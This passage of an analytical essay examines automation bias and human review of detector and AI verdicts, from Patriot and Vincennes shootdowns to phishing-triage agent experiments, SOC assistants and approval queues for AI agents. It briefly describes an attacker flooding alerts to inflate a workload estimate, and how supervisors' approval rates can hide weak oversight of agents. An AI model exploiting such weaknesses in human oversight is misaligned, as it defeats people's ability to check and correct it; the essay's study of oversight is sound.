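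The design estimates workload from data that the submarine already records, so the sailor wouldn't have to wear sensors. For example, it rates workload as high when the submarine is at periscope depth, has a torpedo tube open, is tracking more than 15 other vessels or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It separately estimates exposure to attack, which rises when outside communications are active. Depending on these estimates and the risk of each alert, the software can handle the alert alone, ask the sailor to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, ask for a full review, or send the case to specialists ashore if there is a connection.

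The sailor would therefore get more alerts during quiet periods with open communications. While the submarine was evading a torpedo with no outside connection, only the most important alerts would get through. Periscope depth is harder to handle, because the sailor is busy while outside connections may be open. The design then relies on the AI to assess how important each alert is.

Suppose the operator in the worked example is busy for a quarter of the day, and the system uses a much stricter threshold during those hours, one that would cut false alarms from 1,000 to nine over a full day. During the busy hours, the detector then misses 13% of threats instead of 1%, which adds about three misses every five days. The stricter threshold is still an improvement if the operator would otherwise have ignored the display, because a few strong alerts are more likely to get attention, but it makes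 things worse if the operator would have managed to check most of the alerts. Choosing a threshold for busy periods therefore requires measuring how well people review alerts at different workloads. Conklin and colleagues describe the link between the submarine's data and the quality of human review as a hypothesis.

They also recognise that operators might get used to approving whatever the AI decides, so their design records every alert that the AI handles alone and regularly requires the sailor to review a sample. The sample would have to be large to reveal rare misses, and reviewing it would take up some of the time the system had saved.

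An attacker might also be able to manipulate the workload estimate. The proposal's table of rules leaves out some alert counts because an attacker could influence them, but its description of the estimate includes "the alert volume itself". If the final system used that number, an intruder could trigger many harmless alerts to make the sailor appear overloaded, which would raise the threshold the real attack had to cross.

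## Deferring to the detector

Operators who get used to approving an AI's decisions, as Conklin and colleagues feared the sailor might, have almost the opposite problem to alarm fatigue. They accept the detector's output without looking for evidence against it.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means relying on the system's verdict, or on the absence of an alert, instead of the available evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that result. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no alert, and an error of commission by following its incorrect advice.

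Equifax's staff made an error of omission when their scan found nothing and they left the vulnerable website as it was. The UK Post Office made errors of commission when its faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 postmasters, the people who ran its local branches. According to Kahn and colleagues, those who relied on the software accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were stealing.

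### Two flight simulations

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had participants steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system failed to correct a fault, the participant had to notice and intervene. For some participants, the system always corrected the same share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

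People whose system had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose system had varying reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied. The poor detection in the first experiment therefore required both constant reliability and other work competing for attention.

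*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) also used a simulated flight. Some students had only gauges to monitor, while others also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always right.

On the events that the aid failed to announce, students without it responded correctly 97% of the time and students with it 59%, even though the aid had taken no information away from them. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

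These figures cover only cases where the aid was wrong, so they don't show whether the students would have been better off without it. That also depends on how often it was wrong and how much it helped when it was right. Feedback also matters and may explain why Dixon and colleagues' participants caught nearly all the failures that their miss-prone aid overlooked.

### Attention, experts and training

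*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on complacency and automation bias and argues that both depend on how people divide their attention. People with several tasks give less attention to the automated one because it usually works without their help. If nothing goes wrong, they have no reason to check it more often and may check it even less.

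Researchers have found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Some people followed the aid's advice even after looking at the reading that contradicted it. Requiring analysts to open the logs before closing an alert would therefore not guarantee that they take in what the logs contain.

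Letting people see an aid fail during training does seem to help. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. A security team could include wrong AI verdicts in its training cases.

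### How often should an operator check?

Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more often. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that researchers had inferred complacency from missed failures without establishing how often a good operator would have looked. Suppose a fault is visible for 10 seconds and an operator with other duties does best overall by glancing at the gauge every 30 seconds. That operator will miss two thirds of the faults while doing the job as well as possible.

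Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) objected more broadly, in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, that "complacency" often just renames what needs explaining. Investigators learn that a crew missed a problem, call the crew complacent, and then cite complacency as the reason the crew missed it. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew, for example, didn't notice for more than a day that their ship was off course. Calling them complacent doesn't explain which displays they checked, what those displays showed or why the course looked right.

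A simple model shows what a standard for checking might look like. Suppose a sensor sometimes stops recording and nobody knows until an analyst checks it. Each check costs c, failures happen λ times a day on average, and an unnoticed failure does harm h per day. If the analyst checks every T days and failures are rare, a failure lasts T/2 days on average before the next check, so

cost per day = c/T + λhT/2

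The first term falls as checks become less frequent and the second rises. The total is lowest at

T = √(2c ÷ λh)

Suppose a check takes five minutes, the sensor fails once in 100 days, and a day of unnoticed failure is as harmful as losing 1,000 minutes of analysts' time. The analyst should then check once a day. If engineers make the sensor 100 times more reliable, the best interval becomes ten days. When the improved sensor fails, it will be down for about five days on average before anyone notices. An investigator might well blame the analyst for not checking daily, but daily checks would have made the combined loss from checking and unnoticed failures about five times as large.

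The same formula can show when checks are clearly too rare. At Equifax, the traffic inspection device had been inactive for at least ten months before the attackers arrived. If checking such a device took five minutes and it failed once in ten years, checking it every ten months would be best only if a day without traffic inspection did less harm than losing half a minute of an employee's time.

In practice, an analyst rarely knows λ or h. Silent failures are hard to count, so analysts tend to underestimate λ, and h depends on whether an attack happens during the failure. An attacker may also cause the failure. The formula still makes disagreements about how often to check more useful, because someone who thinks an analyst checked too rarely has to say which of the three numbers the analyst got wrong.

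Parasuraman and Manzey's own definition allows for part of the objection, since it counts monitoring as complacent only if it falls below some standard and affects performance. Bahner and colleagues had such a standard because they knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, and they could count how many of those each participant opened. But few workplaces have a standard this clear, and an accident alone doesn't show what the standard should have been.

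### The Patriot batteries of 2003

An organisation can also make deference normal practice for its operators. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system classifies what its radar detects. In one mode an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot.

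The British inquiry into the first shooting, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification device was not working. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on identifying false alarms.

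This was an error of commission, because the crew followed an incorrect classification. It is less clear whether this was also automation bias. The term implies that the crew had better evidence and disregarded it, but at Kuwait much of the evidence against the classification never reached them.

The Army's approach was especially dangerous because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. *Patriot System Performance* (2005), by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. Patriots shot at two friendly aircraft, or about one in every 20,000 flights, but those two were among only 11 targets engaged. The task force found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software and run the system largely automatically. This would suit a heavy missile attack, when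 people might react too slowly, but most of what the batteries detected in Iraq was friendly aircraft.

Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system. Aegis can also engage targets automatically, but they describe the Army's practice as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. A ship's commander decides beforehand when Aegis may fire without further approval. Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference to doctrine, procedures, training and certification, and conclude that organisations can use similar technology very differently.

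The comparison doesn't prove that the Navy's rules would have saved the two aircraft. Ships and land batteries have different sensors, crews and surroundings, and the Navy did not face the same traffic over Iraq. Relying on people is also dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner despite correct data from Aegis. But the Patriot crews were doing roughly what the Army had taught them, so telling them to be less trusting would not have fixed the main problem.

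### AI verdicts on suspicious emails

Until recently, most security software only raised alerts, and analysts decided whether the activity was malicious. AI systems now investigate alerts and give their own verdicts, often with an explanation. A wrong "not malicious" verdict can lead to both kinds of error at once, because an analyst who accepts it follows incorrect advice and misses an attack.

Analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts without its advice, according to Antipov's *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (October 2026), a Russian article on AI investigators in security centres. The claim probably comes from a Microsoft experiment that Bono describes in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), because that experiment's figures give a similar ratio of 2.7.

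Bono randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The first group saw the emails in random order without AI. The second saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons for each email, with the emails it called malicious listed first. The third saw the emails in the same order as the second but did not know about the AI.

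The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. To make a false "not malicious" verdict, he took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and attached a plausible explanation written for a harmless email. Each queue contained one mistake of this kind and one harmless email wrongly marked as malicious. He told analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" ones were correct.

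| Email and AI verdict | Correct without AI | Correct with the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, marked malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, marked not malicious | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious, wrongly marked not malicious | 83% | 54% |

The alarming ratio comes from the last row. Analysts with AI missed 46% of the malicious emails that the AI had cleared, while analysts without AI missed 17% of the same kind of email. Each analyst saw only one such email, so these are about 26 misses among 56 people and nine among 52. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 percentage points.

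Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because they accepted its planted false alarms only six points more often than the control group made the same mistake, a difference that could be due to chance. But the groups are small enough that a real difference of 20 points could also produce this result, so the experiment is weak evidence that analysts resist wrong "malicious" verdicts.

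The AI's verdicts seem mostly to have changed the analysts' threshold for reporting an email. On emails that the AI called "not malicious", analysts who saw the verdict reported 54% of the malicious ones and 14% of the harmless ones (d′ of about 1.2). Analysts without AI reported 83% and 35% (d′ of about 1.3). Those who saw the verdicts could tell malicious emails from harmless ones almost as well, but needed stronger evidence before disagreeing with the AI.

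Demanding stronger evidence was sensible under the experiment's rules. Participants earned four points for each malicious email they recognised and one for each harmless one, and the best performers received more money. The AI marked 20 emails in each queue "not malicious", and 19 of them were harmless. On these 20, analysts without AI averaged about 15.7 points and analysts who saw the AI's verdicts averaged about 18.5. Someone who accepted all 20 verdicts without reading the emails would have scored 19 in less time.

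By that standard, the analysts who saw the verdicts still checked too much, but the standard changes if a miss is worse. The verdicts prevented about four false alarms and added 0.29 misses per queue, so on these 20 emails they did more harm than good if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Many organisations would put the ratio far higher for a successful phishing attack.

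### Closing what the AI calls harmless

Microsoft's product closes emails that its agent judges harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Bono argues that showing analysts the closed emails would bring little benefit, because they usually agree with "not malicious" verdicts. He estimates that analysts working this way find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or about three times as many under his most pessimistic assumptions. Most of the gain comes from not reading the emails the agent has cleared. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but the time saved is large enough to matter even if his estimate is generous.

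The case for skipping review is weaker than Bono suggests. He cites internal measurements showing that the agent catches close to 80% of malicious emails. If analysts confirm 88% of those and nobody reviews the emails the agent clears, the system catches about 70%. If analysts also review the cleared emails with the agent's verdicts visible, they catch 54% of its misses, and the total rises to about 81%. It would rise to about 87% if they reviewed those emails without seeing the verdicts.

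Each of these gains takes extra time, and reviewers who can't see the verdicts would also raise many more false alarms. A compromise would be to mix some of the cleared emails back into the queue, with the verdicts hidden, and use the results to estimate how many attacks the agent misses.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) examines a similar choice with network attacks. It simulated different policies for responding to an AI's verdicts on 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the response contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When the AI could isolate machines and close alerts by itself if it was at least 80% confident, the response contained only 17, though the median time fell to 8.9 minutes and reviews fell from 76 a day to six. The AI also took about two wrongful actions a day, such as isolating an engineer who was working on an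 incident. The people were simulated, so the experiment can't show how carefully real analysts would review 76 alerts a day.

Like a human operator, an AI may assume that nothing is wrong when a system reports nothing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five AI approaches to triage on 1,247 alerts and found that they often dismissed attacks after a log search returned no records. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, but the log may also be missing or the search may be wrong. All five approaches missed the same 26 attacks, so a second AI opinion would not have helped with those.

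The researchers then built a system that had to retrieve some records before deciding, and it escalated 23 of the 26. They had designed it in response to failures on these same alerts, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Antipov reaches a similar view about missing logs and argues that organisations should restrict an AI's authority to close investigations more tightly than its authority to conduct them.

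Practitioners also seem to worry about over-reliance. Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked it above hallucination, in which an AI invents facts, and one described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The 536 professionals surveyed by SANS, a security training company, were comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it confirm that a threat was real, according to a SANS instructor quoted in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026). Some of that caution may be misplaced, because the clearest harm in Bono's experiment came from the AI confirming that emails were harmless.

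### AI assistants in working security centres

Analysts do not always ask an AI for verdicts. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4, a language model, over ten months from May 2023. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands and other technical data or to improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary by the Australian agency whose researchers led the work, describes them as preferring evidence and context to help them make their own decisions.

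This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict Bono's result. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems or the internet, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it was poorly placed to judge an alert. The study also examined what analysts asked, not how accurate their decisions were. It shows that people can use a language model and still make the decision themselves, at least when the model has little basis for making it.

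*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer AI assistant that did offer verdicts. The researchers built it for a university's security centre, where two of them worked as analysts. It searched the centre's logs and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 cases.

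They kept at least part of its text in 91% of cases but its verdict in only 67%. The disagreements were nearly all in one direction:

| Companion's verdict | Cases | Verdict kept | What analysts did with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | – |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | Closed 26 as benign, 2 as malicious |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | Closed 7 as benign, 1 as uncertain |

Analysts often had good reasons to rate a case as less serious than the AI companion did. Of the 26 uncertain cases they closed as benign, 15 involved a type of network tunnel that the analysts knew students commonly set up, but the companion lacked this information. In one of the seven "malicious" verdicts they reversed, the companion had mistakenly reported that a known piece of malware was on the machine, when the alert mentioned it only as background information.

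But no analyst overruled any of the companion's 38 "benign" verdicts. The companion may have been right every time, or analysts may have checked those cases less carefully, as Bono's did. Banstola and colleagues didn't have anyone judge the cases independently, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Three analysts also handled 100 of the 108 cases.

The companion became popular only after the researchers added screenshots of the websites and databases it had consulted. Analysts used it on three cases in the first four weeks and on 105 afterwards. With the screenshots, they could see that a search result was genuine without repeating the search. But a screenshot doesn't show whether the companion looked in the right place. In the malware mistake, it looked up the malware in a public database, and a screenshot of that page would have been accurate but irrelevant to the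 machine in question.

### When assistance helps

People who rely on an AI make some mistakes they would have avoided alone, but they also avoid others. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured both effects among people reviewing court documents with an AI assistant. The reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and it prevented more errors than it caused.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that a language model helped non-experts raise fewer false alarms about phishing emails and miss fewer intrusions in network traffic. The 58 participants each judged only a few examples. Everyone in the intrusion task worked alone first and with the AI second, so practice may explain part of the improvement on that task. Participants also accepted confident answers more readily, whether or not the answers were right.

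Assistance may help people least on the cases where organisations most want human judgement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 general questions that an AI had passed to people because its confidence was low. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. With one form of assistance, people adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Treating right suggestions as signals and wrong ones as noise gives a d′ of about 0.5, which means people could barely tell them apart.

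Designers can encourage independent judgement in several ways. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. Singh and colleagues warn that such methods can push people towards relying on the AI too little. An analyst who must first investigate every case alone also loses most of the time the AI was meant to save. Requiring analysts to decide first in only a random sample of cases would take less time, and would also show how often they and the AI disagree when neither has seen the other's answer.

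### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents can also ask permission before they act. In November 2026 Microsoft announced Perception, a platform whose agents sort alerts and investigate attacks. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*, security teams must approve high-impact actions. People who supervise such agents may soon have a queue of approval requests as well as a queue of alerts. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that companies will deploy agents by the thousands, and that human approval is a common safeguard but not always the recommended one.

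A company can easily record how often people approve these requests, but a high approval rate may mean that supervisors are careless or that the agent rarely asks for anything harmful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A supervisor who reads them all and refuses those ten approves 99%. So does one who refuses ten at random, but that supervisor lets through about ten harmful requests on average.

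The rate can help show how many harmful requests got through if the company knows roughly how many there were. If 50 of the 1,000 requests were harmful and the supervisor refused only ten, then at least 40 harmful requests got through. A company that already knew which requests were harmful would have little need for the supervisor. A company without that knowledge could get similar evidence by planting harmful requests in a setting where the agent can't carry them out, and counting how many the supervisor refuses.

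An average acceptance rate can also hide large differences between kinds of verdict. In Banstola's study, analysts accepted 67% of the AI's verdicts overall, but they accepted all of its benign verdicts, 73% of its malicious ones and 30% of its uncertain ones. A company that saw only the overall figure might think its analysts were questioning every kind of verdict, when they never overruled a benign one, the kind most likely to hide a missed attack.

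A supervisor can sometimes approve an action quickly and still supervise well. A programmer may approve an agent's edits without reading them because the edits are easy to undo and she plans to test the finished program. That is reasonable if a mistake does no damage before the test. It would be unwise to approve a request to delete backups or disconnect a hospital's server in the same way, even if the agent had already made a thousand sensible requests.

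## Misjudged and undelivered warnings

A warning can have no effect even when the detector works and its operator is paying attention. Someone may misread correct data, or a correct judgement may never reach the people who are about to act. Commanders may discount operators' reports. An organisation may recognise a danger without deciding who is responsible for responding to it.

These failures tend to look more obvious afterwards than they did at the time. Once people know that an attack happened, they notice the clues that pointed to it and forget similar clues that were not followed by an attack. It is fairer to ask what such evidence usually meant at the time, and what it would have taken to check it or act on it.

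### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying about 290 people, near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had tracked the aircraft correctly throughout. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, used the system's recordings to reconstruct the seven-minute flight.

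| Time (GMT) | Nautical miles from the ship | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the airliner after take-off from Bandar Abbas |
| 06:50 | 40 | Crew members report an Iranian F-14 fighter; the ship begins warnings on the international distress frequency |
| 06:51 | 28 | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | The aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet; the captain holds fire |
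| 06:53 | 15–16 | A nearby American ship gives the last warning |
| 06:54 | 8–9 | The captain fires, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The recordings show that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. But in the last 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Rogers decided to fire, a crew member responsible for tracking aircraft began reporting that this one was descending. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined the case suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone certain of an attack perceives information that fits that belief. This is plausible for a tired man in the middle of a battle, but nobody could test it afterwards.

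The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking it, although the console in front of him also displayed the altitude. He knew the people making the reports and considered them reliable. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending, but the investigators couldn't establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently or had only heard it over the ship's voice circuits.

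The F-14 label had a similarly weak basis. An operator had picked up a single identification signal of a kind that Iranian F-14s used. His equipment did not follow a moving target automatically, so he may still have been interrogating the area around Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The signal never reappeared, and the ship's main radar system registered only the code that the airport's control tower had assigned to the airliner.

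The displays made these mistakes harder to catch. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so he relied on his adviser while he concentrated on the Iranian gunboats his ship was fighting.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not settled Captain Rogers's decision, because an aircraft at that height and distance could have attacked whether or not it was climbing. General Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the report "may have been pivotal". Rogers's earlier behaviour gives some support to Crist's view. At 20 miles he had permission to fire and his adviser was asking him to, but he waited because the ship had detected no military radar signals from the aircraft, so he was evidently still weighing the evidence.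 At nine miles, though, he had little time to wait for more.

The schedule listed ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day, while Fogarty lists F-14 patrols from there on eight occasions in the preceding week or so. On an ordinary day, an aircraft leaving the airport was therefore roughly ten times as likely to be civilian as to be an F-14. But the ship was in a gun battle, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and the flight was 27 minutes late and did not answer any warnings. These facts made an attack more likely, but each was also compatible with a delayed airliner whose crew wasn't listening to the distress frequency.

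A descent would have been stronger evidence, because an airliner has little reason to lose height minutes after take-off. The report of a descent was therefore the one most worth checking, and the adviser could have checked it at a glance. Crowe recommended that air-warfare officers confirm important reports, especially those that change the picture just as a captain is about to fire, though he rightly noted that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the middle of a battle. He also suggested that the large screens show whether an aircraft is ascending or descending.

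Crist issued the adviser a letter of censure for not making sure his information was accurate. Crowe thought the letter was unjustified, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

The error persisted after the battle. The ship's report to its commander repeated that the aircraft had been descending, and Crowe first told the public that it had been diving and was outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The recordings showed that both statements were wrong. Without the recordings, investigators would have had to rely on witnesses, several of whom would have supported the mistaken account.

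### The Gettysburg

In December 2024 the *Gettysburg*, a cruiser of the same class, shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Its crew was also under pressure. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the strike group had entered the Red Sea only seven days earlier and had launched its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen hours before the shootdown. The Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

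In 1988, Fogarty considered the *Vincennes*'s training and equipment satisfactory, and Crowe wrote that its captain had no other prudent course, given what he believed. The investigation of the *Gettysburg*, by contrast, found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment as well as a rapid series of mistakes that night, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy's summary, reprinted by SeaWaves, emphasises a lack of integrated training opportunities. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials insisted the shooting was preventable despite the pressure of combat.

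A shooting can be both reasonable and preventable. A captain may make a defensible decision from what his crew tells him in five minutes, even though the Navy had months to train that crew better or repair its equipment. Investigators who begin with the last five minutes will tend to find a person at fault, as they could have done with the Patriot crews in 2003. Hindsight can distort the longer view too, because most ships that deploy with rushed training don't shoot down their own aircraft and so are never the subject of a 152-page report.

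### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Reviewers correctly dismissed an alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland within two minutes, but armed police still handcuffed a 16-year-old.

The school's cameras feed software called Omnilert, which looks for objects that resemble guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, who had been eating crisps outside the school. The company blamed the lighting on the crisp packet, while the state's education inspector general concluded that the position and movement of his hand had triggered the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

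- At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert sent an alert for review.
- Between 7:05 and 7:06 two school safety officials and a police department employee who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

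In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said that about eight police cars came and that the officers pointed guns at him.

The principal had received the alert only for information. Under the district's procedure, the central safety office decides whether to call the police. But the message linked to a video of what might be a student with a gun, and few people would treat that as mere information. According to the inspector general's report, as described by The Baltimore Banner, the cancellation arrived as a text message, which someone enlarging the image on a phone could easily overlook. The principal tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had searched the grounds.

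The police department also had the correct information. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked there, and one of its employees had helped cancel it. Seventeen minutes passed between the cancellation and the first officer's arrival, but nobody connected the precinct's call with the cancelled alert in time. The call also didn't mention that software had flagged the object and three people had dismissed it. Officers who know this will probably approach a teenager differently from officers who hear only that someone has a weapon.

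A rough calculation shows how much difference the missed text message could have made. Fewer than 1% of the district's alerts had required a call to the police. The calculation assumes that 1% of alerts involve a real gun and that the reviewers are as good as the one in the earlier worked example, who recognised 90% of real threats and wrongly passed on 5% of false alarms. An unreviewed alert then has a one in 100 chance of being real, and a cancelled alert has a chance of about one in 940.

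Without the cancellation, the principal's decision would be easier to defend. Many parents would want a school to call the police about a one-in-100 chance of a gun. If the reviewers had been wrong and Allen had been armed, the same call would have looked like a valuable second check. But the principal did not know what the reviewers had decided, and so was not overruling them.

The district promised retraining and told administrators to raise concerns directly with senior safety officials. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use the Omnilert app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Training alone may not have been enough, because investigators heard that administrators had already been trained in person before the system went live, though the district could not produce attendance records. The inspector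 general also warned that once a school involves the police, it loses control over what happens to the alert. A cancellation therefore has to reach everyone who received the alert before one of them passes it on.

### The observers on the Gaza border

At the Nahal Oz army base, less than a kilometre from Gaza, young Israeli women soldiers, most of them junior in rank, watched the border on video screens. For months before 7 October 2023, these observers warned that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, seemed to be preparing a major attack, but their superiors dismissed their concerns, according to To Vima's *How the massacre of Israeli female soldiers came to symbolize Oct. 7*. A paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, reaches the same conclusion about the observers and many junior intelligence analysts.

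At 3:03 a.m. on the night before the attack, Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, told other security bodies that several Hamas brigades were activating networks of mobile phones and that this could point to an attack (Michigan Public, 2025). Agents had discounted the activation of 45 SIM cards because Hamas had activated a similar number a year earlier. At 4:00 the army's brigade and division headquarters received a report of two breaches in the border fence near Nahal Oz. At 4:30 the head of Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a small team went south.

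The battalions on the border were not told about the wider signs because, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, officers feared revealing how Israel gathered its intelligence and the signs had not reached the threshold for a formal alert. It had also become unclear whether the units that collected information or those that analysed it were responsible for interpreting the signs. An interviewee in JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* said that reports arrived separately and nobody combined them into a changing picture. Israel had far better sensors than Fighter Command did in 1940, but that night it had no equivalent of the map at Bentley Priory, on which Fighter Command combined its reports.

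The observers gave warning when the attack came. According to Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, an account of the army's inquiry into the base, one of them reported the first attackers at 6:31, before they had broken through the fence. Others reported explosions and further breaches over the next few minutes, and by 6:42 their commander had assembled a full picture for the forces in the area. But only one soldier was guarding the whole base that morning, the tank crews were not on standby, and the machine guns were locked away. Attackers broke into the base within the hour, and 53 soldiers died there, including 16 observers.

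The inquiry into Nahal Oz did not examine the earlier warnings or how commanders responded to them. The army's wider findings list a lack of strategic and tactical warning among its intelligence failures, according to Ynetnews, whereas the Institute for Defense Analyses says that military intelligence had both kinds. The word "warning" may have a different meaning in each account, because observers and analysts can report danger many times without the intelligence service adopting their conclusion and issuing its own warning. The inquiries also do not establish whether commanders discounted the observers because of their rank, age or sex, or because the reports conflicted with a settled belief that Hamas did not want a war.

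The observers also had incomplete information. Sokol reports in *IDF surveillance troops testify to glitches, neglect, no warfare training* that a former observer told a civilian commission about broken cameras and malfunctioning surveillance balloons. On the evening before the attack, Hamas briefed some of its fighters a kilometre or two from the border, and nobody in the army noticed.

Hamas had activated a similar number of SIM cards before without attacking, so the activation looked less alarming that night than it does in hindsight. But one harmless precedent is very weak evidence that another activation is harmless. Even if half of all such activations came before an attack, the first would still have an even chance of being harmless.

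Months of warnings without an attack can also make the people who give them seem unreliable. But the observers were warning that Hamas was preparing, and a quiet week did not show that they were wrong. If a commander had been certain that an attack would come within the next year, with every day equally likely, the chance on any particular day would have been about 0.3%. That is too low to keep every soldier at a fighting position day and night, but high enough to justify having tank crews ready at dawn and machine guns within reach.

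The army could have taken such precautions without believing that an attack was coming that morning, and without revealing secret sources. A commander can order soldiers to be awake and armed at dawn without telling them about the SIM cards. The army had in fact told troops near the fence to delay their morning patrol because of the breaches, which the investigators thought probably had nothing to do with the invasion.

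### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic.

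OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that its reviewers had concluded that the user had broken its rules but had decided not to refer the account to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The company's threshold for a referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by Seek Your Sounds, a Canadian radio site.

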